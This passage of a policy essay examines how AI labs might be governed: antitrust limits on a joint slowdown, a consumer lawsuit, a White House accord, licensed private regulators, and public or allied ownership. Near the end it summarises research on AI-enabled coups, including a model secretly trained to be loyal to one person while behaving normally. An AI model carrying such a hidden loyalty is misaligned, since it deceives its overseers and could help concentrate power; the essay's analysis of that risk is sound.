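Altman then went further than Amodei, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

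Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

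Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei lead the response, because his company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead depends on its form. A speed limit on every laboratory would keep them in the same order, whereas a cap on model capability would let the others catch up and so hurt the leader most. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress is closer to a speed limit, which strengthens Karpf's objection.

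### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want a court order against the slowdown and damages of three times their losses.

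The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that anyone's safety concerns are fake.

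The case has obvious weaknesses. A company may copy a competitor's public policy without agreeing to anything, and Altman promised to match access for evaluators, which need not delay a model. Since a 1961 case about railways and truckers, the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby together for laws that would restrict competition, so asking for a waiver is not an offence. The plaintiffs must also prove a loss. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their concern for paying subscribers, but they would struggle to show which better model a subscriber would otherwise have had and what it would have been worth.

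Lehane's statement is more dangerous for the companies. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand records of what three competitors discussed over several weeks.

### The White House Accord

President Trump responded to the safety concerns with self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

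Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The Accord at least gives the public something to hold the companies to, but the only penalty for breaking it would be some damage to a company's reputation.

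AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request in October as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The exemption would go much further than permission to talk about safety, and it would be easier to abuse.

A president's encouragement also does not protect companies in court. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme, but the Supreme Court said that only Congress could grant immunity. The Accord is probably safe anyway, because its reported terms do not limit what the companies may build or sell.

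### What competitors may agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and that a joint pause closely resembles one.

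The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had limited how many football games they would televise. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college teams can't produce games without some joint rules. It still struck down the limit. A laboratory could argue that safe AI also requires joint rules, though laboratories have produced models separately for years.

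Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But to rely on that, a company's lawyers would have to recommend risking years of litigation, and triple damages if the company lost.

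Antitrust authorities have acted against agreements to slow innovation before. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal case over an alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI laboratories would claim that their agreements made products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreements kept cars dirtier. The EU would find it hard to approve even a good agreement in advance. Constantin notes that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability.

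Much depends on how the laboratories arrange a pause. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a laboratory pauses development of a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other laboratories learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once the danger is under control. The table combines Felstead's views on pauses with how courts have usually treated safety standards in other industries.

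| What the laboratories do | Likely treatment in American courts |
|---|---|
| One pauses on its own | Lawful, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| They share details of an attack | Probably lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| They write a common test, and each decides what to do with the result | Rule of reason, and probably lawful if the process is fair |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, since one laboratory's failure restricts another's output |
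| They promise each other to pause | Could be illegal per se |
| They pause because a statute requires it | Lawful |

Felstead points out that each feature a pause needs in order to hold is also evidence of an illegal agreement. The laboratories would have to commit to the pause, tell each other about failures, check compliance and punish cheating.

Common tests are safer legally, but companies can abuse them too. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic pipe in its model safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the leading company could be liable under antitrust law. Some of the safety concerns about plastic pipe may have been genuine, but the recruits had come mainly to protect steel. A rule that every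 frontier model must pass a test only the leaders can afford could shut out smaller competitors in the same way.

### Exemption, guidance or supervision

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. Some thought existing law could separate honest cooperation from collusion, and one suggested using an ordinary standards organisation. The most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. For example, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

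The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. In March, Felstead recommended new guidance in Lawfare, so that companies would know the agencies would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

Guidance would protect the laboratories less than the Chamber's experts imply. It does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped four consumers from suing. Guidance would be most useful for research and information-sharing, where the companies' legal position is already fairly strong.

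Only Congress can give laboratories complete protection from antitrust law. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with a narrow exemption for laboratories that share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would cover a warning about hackers but not an agreement to slow AI development. A broader exemption might be hard to repeal. Congress exempted insurers in 1945, and health insurers kept the exemption until 2021. If Congress wanted to exempt a slowdown, it could at least make the exemption expire after two years and exclude agreements about prices, customers and the release of models that pass their tests.

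*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes putting safety talks under public supervision instead. The US Defense Production Act already provides a model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Officials run the meetings that draw up the agreement, the antitrust agencies can attend, and a full transcript is kept. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment for hospitals.

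Supervised talks seem better than Amodei's original request, in which the government would only have to permit discussions. A supervising official can object if the companies move from discussing test results to discussing launch dates. But supervision works only if the administration wants the talks to succeed. The current administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption and may not want supervised talks either. An official who wanted faster progress could also press the companies to weaken a standard.

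A law that required the pause would avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation to limit how fast AI could improve itself, alongside mandatory tests and embedded evaluators. The laboratories would then not need an agreement with each other, though they would still have a large say in what the law required.

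### Private regulators with a government licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that falls between industry agreements and a new government agency. The government would license several private bodies to write safety standards and check that laboratories met them. Laboratories could choose whether to join. Those that joined and met the standards would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

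Suppose a criminal used a certified model to break into the hospital group's network, causing the group $10 million in losses. The group could sue the criminal but not the provider. The protection would not apply if the model ranked a patient wrongly during ordinary triage, because nobody would have misused it.

Ball defends this bargain by arguing that the law already treats other basic services in much the same way. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the telephone company. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Only about half of the money paid out in American tort cases reaches them, compared with roughly 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But Ball's proposal would not pay the hospital group anything in place of its lost right to sue. A compensation fund could do so if the laboratories had to pay into it as a condition of their protection.

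The private bodies could also help with the antitrust problem. Ball notes that laboratories would benefit from sharing safety research but risk breaking the law if they do so directly, so an independent body could pass the information between them.

A laboratory would join the scheme only if it expected misuse claims to cost more than certification. If certification cost $20 million a year, a laboratory expecting $50 million in annual claims would join, but one expecting $5 million would not, perhaps because courts had tended to rule in favour of AI companies. Although the scheme would replace these lawsuits, it therefore depends on the threat of them to attract members.

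Competition between the private bodies could also weaken their standards. Ball wants several of them so that they can try different methods. But if one demanded six weeks of tests and another two, a laboratory in a hurry would choose the second, and the first would lose income until it relaxed its standard. This can happen with medical devices in Europe, where manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that certify their products. In *How a Fake Hip Showed up Failings in European Device Regulation* (2012), Deborah Cohen described how journalists invented a hip implant with the same faults as one already withdrawn for poisoning patients, and found a certifier willing to approve it.

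The government would authorise and oversee the private bodies, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The most promising safeguard may be to stop laboratories from choosing their own inspector. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this idea on factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally picked and paid their pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

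Random assignment would remove some of the competition that Ball values, though each body could still use its own methods on the laboratories assigned to it. With only about five frontier laboratories, a body could also expect to be assigned the same one again soon, which might make it wary of offending that laboratory.

### Nuclear operators, stockbrokers and Meta

Some industries have run shared or semi-independent supervisors for decades. Three of these industries differ in who has power over the supervisor and what the supervisor can do to a company that ignores it.

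| Body | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Nuclear operators | The operators | A bad rating, which can raise insurance costs |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Brokerage firms | Member firms elect some governors, and the board appoints others, including members of the public | Expulsion from the industry |
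| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta chose the first chairs, who helped choose the rest | An order to restore or remove a post |

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the operators' chief executives, and the industry's joint insurer takes them into account. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's owner for years with little effect. After the closure, it sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

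Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules after the accident and could close a plant. Both missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

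In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that nuclear operators cooperated because another accident at any plant might have closed the whole industry. AI companies have a similar reason to cooperate, and Amodei urged every laboratory to act as if OpenAI's incident had been its own. But most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same hospitals, so each has more to lose by admitting a fault to the other.

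FINRA has much stronger powers. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong, so a broker it expels is out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator that could put a laboratory out of business would probably need a public body to oversee it too.

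FINRA's predecessor, an association of securities dealers, also shows how a shared body can overlook collusion among its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers. The association then gave outsiders a larger role, and the dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

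Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. It decides at most a few dozen a year, while Meta decides millions. A trust funds the board, which makes it harder for Meta to cut off its salaries after an unwelcome ruling. Meta has to carry out rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but the board's advice on policy isn't binding. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. A similar board at an AI provider could hear an appeal from a hospital that had lost its account by mistake, but it could do little about a plan to retire the model for every hospital.

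An AI body with FINRA's powers would need a law against selling frontier models without membership. That would make expulsion a serious threat, but it would also give existing providers a say over who could compete with them. A body modelled on INPO would avoid this, because membership would be voluntary and the pressure to join would come from insurers and customers. Forty hospital groups buying together, for example, could refuse any provider that had not passed the body's inspection, but only if there were enough other providers to choose from.

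The small number of laboratories would be a problem for either model. If members paid dues in proportion to their API revenue, Anthropic would supply more than half the budget and could cripple the body by leaving. A public levy would be safer, as would a board with a majority of outsiders.

Some seats on a shared standards body should go to customers, who would notice when a safety standard began to serve another purpose. If providers agreed to give hospitals at least six months' notice before retiring a model, hospitals would have time to test a replacement. But if providers agreed to offer no more than 60 days, they would be suppressing competition over a term that hospitals badly need, even if they called it a common standard for withdrawing old models safely.

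## Public ownership and public supply

If a government trusted neither the providers' boards nor their agreements with each other, it could buy a stake in a provider or supply a model itself. These plans give the public very different things, though people often call them all public ownership.

| Arrangement | Who gets the income | Who votes | Who decides on access | Who runs the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
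| Passive public shareholding | The public, in proportion to its shares | Mostly private owners | The company | The company's managers |
| Controlling public stake | The public and private shareholders | The government has the deciding votes | Directors whom the government elects | Managers whom those directors can replace |
| Full nationalisation | The state, which also bears any losses | The state alone | The state | Officials, or a contractor they hire |
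| Public option (a public service beside private ones) | Usually nobody, as taxpayers fund it | The public body's own board | The public body, for its own model | The public body, while private laboratories carry on |
| Joint project of several states | Member states, by share | Member states, by treaty | Member states, by treaty | A joint organisation or a contractor |

The hospital group would care mostly about the last two columns. A dividend for the public would not keep its triage model running.

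### What a 5% stake would buy

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he spoke of the American public becoming "a partner" in the industry.

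Four weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* adds that OpenAI wanted other leading American developers to put 5% of their shares into an investment vehicle. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. Sam Altman had first suggested a government stake in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the idea predates the government's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. The offer looked like a peace gesture because that request had come only days before.

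The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases that figure on OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at its offer price and about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The United States has roughly 270 million adults.

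| Valuation | 5% stake | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026: $852bn | $42.6bn | $158 |
| OpenAI, latest target: $1,250bn | $62.5bn | $231 |
| Anthropic, offer price: $1,500bn | $75.0bn | $278 |
| Anthropic, first close: $1,750bn | $87.5bn | $324 |

These figures are asset values, and people could spend the money only if the government sold the shares. If a fund instead paid out 5% of its value each year, each adult would receive about $12 a year from the OpenAI stake at the latest target.

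The stake would confer almost no control. OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors, so an ordinary shareholder with 5% cannot elect any of them. At Anthropic, many of the largest holdings carry no general vote, so a 5% stake in the company, held as voting shares, might make up 8% of those shares. But together those shares have only 49.9% of the general vote, so the government would have about 4%, and the founders' special share would always outvote it. Lichtenberg reports that the prospectus warns ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

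Large investors have accepted non-voting shares. Google, Nvidia and five other companies paid $26 billion for Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, and Zinner notes that all of these shares were non-voting. The 5% of Anthropic in its own Public Benefit Fund is also non-voting.

In August 2025 the US government converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 a share. The stake is mostly passive, since the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

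Even without votes, a government with a stake in an AI company would lose money if the company's value fell. If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% holding would fall by about $6 billion at the latest target valuation. That is only $23 per adult, but the officials who ran the fund would have to report the loss. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* mentions critics who object that the government would be both shareholder and referee. This conflict of interest would be worse if the government held shares in only some providers. In June, Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic would gain if it suspended Claude and customers moved to ChatGPT.

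*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the laboratories may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Offering the government a cheap stake could be good insurance, because giving up 5% of the company would cost OpenAI's shareholders much less than a long ban on its best model.

The national wealth fund recommended in OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) would create less of a conflict. It would own a mixture of AI companies and businesses that use AI, and AI companies would provide some of its money. Citizens who own no shares would still benefit from growth. If OpenAI made up 3% of the fund, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the fund's value by only 0.3%, so the fund's managers would have little reason to lobby for the company.

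Some of the public will get a stake without any new law. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans were set to profit from Anthropic's listing. But these plans benefit the public employees who belong to them and do nothing for self-employed workers with no savings.

### The half that Sanders wants

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each company would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of every class. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

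Anthropic would have to double its number of shares, and the government would pay nothing for the new ones. If nothing else changed, a share worth $83 would then be worth $41.50, and every shareholder, including any teachers' pension fund, would lose half the value of its shares. The companies would surely argue in court that this was a seizure of property without compensation, whatever Congress called it.

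*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, compares the proposed fund to those in Norway and Alaska. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic are worth about $1.4 trillion at recent valuations, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud businesses. The fund could pay out up to 5% of its value a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for every person in the United States.

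It is hard to see where that cash would come from. Sanders expects the fund to keep its shares and rely on dividends, though he told reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The fund's half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at the offer price, so a 5% payout would require $37.5 billion in dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same amount, for a total of $75 billion. That is nearly all of Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate, which must also cover computing costs.

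The government would gain more control than income. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put as many directors as it could on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The government's directors could pursue these goals even if shareholders lost money, so they would not have to balance them against shareholders' interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation must.

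At most companies, half the votes would be enough to control the board, because the other shareholders rarely all vote together. Anthropic would be an exception, because its trust elects four of the seven directors with a single special share. The bill covers every class of shares, so on a literal reading Anthropic would have to issue a second special share to the government. The trust and the commission would then have one vote each, and neither could fill any of those four seats without the other's agreement.

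The U.S. Senate bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies, so the commission could not use them to slow every laboratory down at once. The rule is a sensible guard against a government-run cartel, but it would also prevent one of the more useful things a common owner could do about a race between laboratories.

The five goals also do not mention customers. A commission that wanted large public dividends might welcome higher AI prices for hospitals, unless it counted affordable care as part of public safety.

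The bill's structural separation is stricter than the remedies courts have imposed on technology companies. Each AI business would have 90 days to separate from any company that did other work, including by ending shared ownership. Google would have to spin off its AI division, and Amazon would have to give up its stake in Anthropic. AT&T had about two years to prepare for its break-up, which divided the company along a clearer line.

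Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with so much money in these companies would never let them fail. The bill bars the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could rescue them with other money. A provider that expected a rescue might commit to spending even more on computing.

The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but few of them have had to vote on an idea this radical, and Trump could still veto it.

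A government can also get some control without income. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying a mill in Illinois after officials objected. A similar share in an AI provider could require the provider to get official consent before retiring a model that hospitals use. That would meet the hospital group's needs better than a dividend, but it would also let a president favour particular customers.

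### Taking over a laboratory

Trump, Altman and Sanders all stop short of full nationalisation, under which the state would own the whole company and decide who could use its models. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. It wanted the government to pay private companies to do the work rather than take them over.

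During the Manhattan Project, the US government owned the plants that made material for the first atomic bombs, and companies such as DuPont ran them. The government still owns most of its nuclear weapons laboratories and hires contractors to operate them. A nationalised Anthropic might therefore keep most of its managers and engineers, with the government giving them new orders.

A president probably could not nationalise a laboratory without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At the recent valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost $2.75 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year.

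For that price the government might not get the most valuable part, the staff. OpenAI's staff forced out most of a board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Researchers who disliked working for the state could leave too, unless the law also stopped other companies from hiring them for similar work. Government pay would not help keep them, since even the staff of Sanders's commission could earn no more than a senior federal official, less than $200,000 a year.

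A nationalised provider could give the hospital group everything it has asked for so far, including a low price and years of notice. But the provider might also resemble Hirschman's Nigerian railway, because the state would cover its losses. If the state took over every laboratory, the hospitals could not switch to a competitor. They could complain to their representatives in Congress, who would also be hearing from every other customer.

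### Public models and research computers

A public option avoids the cost of buying a laboratory. Switzerland has one of the best working examples. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They also published how they assembled its training data, which is rare even among open models.

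Before the final stages of training, Apertus averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. That is respectable for a university project, but Llama 3.1 was more than a year old by then and had never been the best model available. Apertus was also weaker at mathematics and programming than the strongest open models at the time. A hospital could reasonably test it for turning notes into records, but it would be a poor choice for triage if triage needs the strongest model.

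The budgets explain most of the difference.

| Project | Public money | Computing | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | About 20 million francs over four years for the wider Swiss programme, plus a computer that cost about 100 million | Over 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which other scientists also use | An open model level with Llama 3.1 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million | 5,448 similar chips | Computing time for researchers |
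| National AI Research Resource, United States | $2.6 billion over six years, as an official task force proposed in 2023 | In its pilot, time on existing public machines and donated cloud credits | Support for more than 400 research projects by mid-2025 |

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the Swiss programme's four-year grant about every five and a half hours, and as much as the Swiss computer cost in a little over a day. Training Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 140 times as many, if the estimate in Our World in Data is right.

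The American research cloud is larger on paper, but it serves researchers rather than hospitals. The $2.6 billion its task force proposed would cover about 24 days of Anthropic's spending, and Congress had not provided money on that scale by the end of 2025. The pilot relied partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so academics who wanted an alternative to the big providers were using credits from those same providers.

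California's disclosure law, SB 53, also created a consortium to plan a public cloud called CalCompute. The consortium must deliver its plan by 1 January 2027, and the law made the project conditional on funding from the legislature, so CalCompute is not yet evidence of what a state can build.

A public laboratory at the frontier would need a much larger budget than the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research outside medicine. The foundation has about $9 billion a year for all the sciences it supports, and Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a single quarter. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could in principle afford such a laboratory, but Congress would have to keep funding it even in years when its model was worse than those of private competitors.

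Publicly supplied AI can be useful even if it is well behind the frontier. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company created in 1933, to serve as a "yardstick" for judging private electricity prices. Private companies objected, with some justification, that its cheap federal financing made the comparison unfair. A public AI model could serve as a similar yardstick for routine work, though several open-weight models already keep that market competitive at no cost to taxpayers.

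Testing may be a more promising job for a public body than supplying a model. Hospital groups could share the software and test cases for a second triage model, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay. A public body could pay for them once and publish them. This would make it easier to leave any provider, including a public one, and would not require a new model.

### Intelsat and a laboratory owned by allies

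Countries that can't afford a frontier laboratory alone could share one. The best-known model is Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in August 1964, when the United States was far ahead of its allies in satellites and rockets.

Members paid for the system in proportion to their shares. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held the American share of 61% and managed the satellites. The founders agreed to reduce their own shares proportionally to give later members up to 17%. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or 50.6%.

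Votes were proportional to shares, so the United States could block any decision. But important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes beyond those of the largest member, so in practice Comsat had to win over some of the Europeans to pass them.

The members renegotiated these terms, and new agreements took effect in 1973. Each member's share then depended on how much it used the satellites. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, however much it owned. A major decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or nearly all the governors regardless of their shares. Comsat's management contract ended in 1979, and Intelsat's own staff took over.

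Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill recommend this model for AI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) They think the United States is more likely to join a project it leads than one that gives every country an equal vote. Allies would accept a smaller say in return for access and a share of the benefits. A small group could also start quickly and admit others later.

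Under a partnership like this, a hospital in Lyon would depend on a laboratory that France partly owned. If each country's votes depended on how much it used the models, countries whose hospitals relied on them most would have more say over when to retire them. Banks control SWIFT in a similar way, but here governments would cast the votes, and they might care more about defence than about triage.

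Intelsat's history also shows why allies might be wary. In the early 1970s France and Germany built a satellite called Symphonie but had no suitable rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The June 2026 suspension of Claude could similarly lead allies who doubt that access will last to develop their own AI.

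A treaty could prohibit one member from cutting off another's access to the model, but members could rely on that promise more if they kept copies of the model in their own data centres. Each extra copy would also increase the risk of theft. Intelsat did not face this risk because its satellites, unlike a model, could not be copied as files.

Intelsat also started almost from nothing, whereas a shared AI laboratory would have to compete with or absorb Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If it competed, it would face the same costs as a national public laboratory, but more governments would share them. If it absorbed them, its members would need to compensate shareholders and give up much of the competition that currently protects customers. Either way, China would probably stay out. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and set up its own network.

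Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, after 37 years of joint ownership by its members. Private satellites and undersea cables had taken some of its business, and an American law of 2000 had put pressure on it to privatise. A small intergovernmental body remained to protect service to poorer countries. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005, it filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and the Luxembourg company SES bought it in 2025.

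### When the state owns the laboratory

Governments already control armies, police and courts. A government that also owned the best AI would combine two kinds of power that are now mostly separate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that attempts to put advanced computing under central control could themselves lead to repression. David Sacks has said that he worries less about an AI like the one in *The Terminator* than about a government like the one in *1984* using AI.

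*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could help a leader or small group seize power. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed the help of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader might need hardly anyone. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace officials with AI that obeys only the leader. A developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person but behave normally until that person needed it. Or a small group could keep the strongest capabilities to itself and use them to plan a takeover or break into military systems.

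State ownership would make the first and third of these easier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why separate ownership can matter. The company could refuse to allow mass surveillance and could sue when the government punished it. If the government had controlled Anthropic's board, Hegseth would not have needed to set a deadline, and the company's leaders would not have sued.

But the same paper lists the heads of AI companies among those who might seize power, and a secret loyalty would be easiest to plant in a laboratory with few outside checks. At xAI, neither voters nor other shareholders can remove Elon Musk. Sanders argues that his commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public", unlike the laboratories' decisions today. He also complains that AI companies can spend money against politicians who oppose them, so private control can weaken public oversight as well.

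Private control seems less dangerous than state control as long as there are several laboratories, because they compete with each other and must obey the law. That advantage would shrink if one company pulled far ahead, or if a president depended on it so heavily that prosecutors left it alone. A state monopoly would be riskier than a private one, because no stronger body could restrain it. The case against a 5% non-voting state stake is much weaker, and a Swiss-style public model spreads power because anyone can download it.

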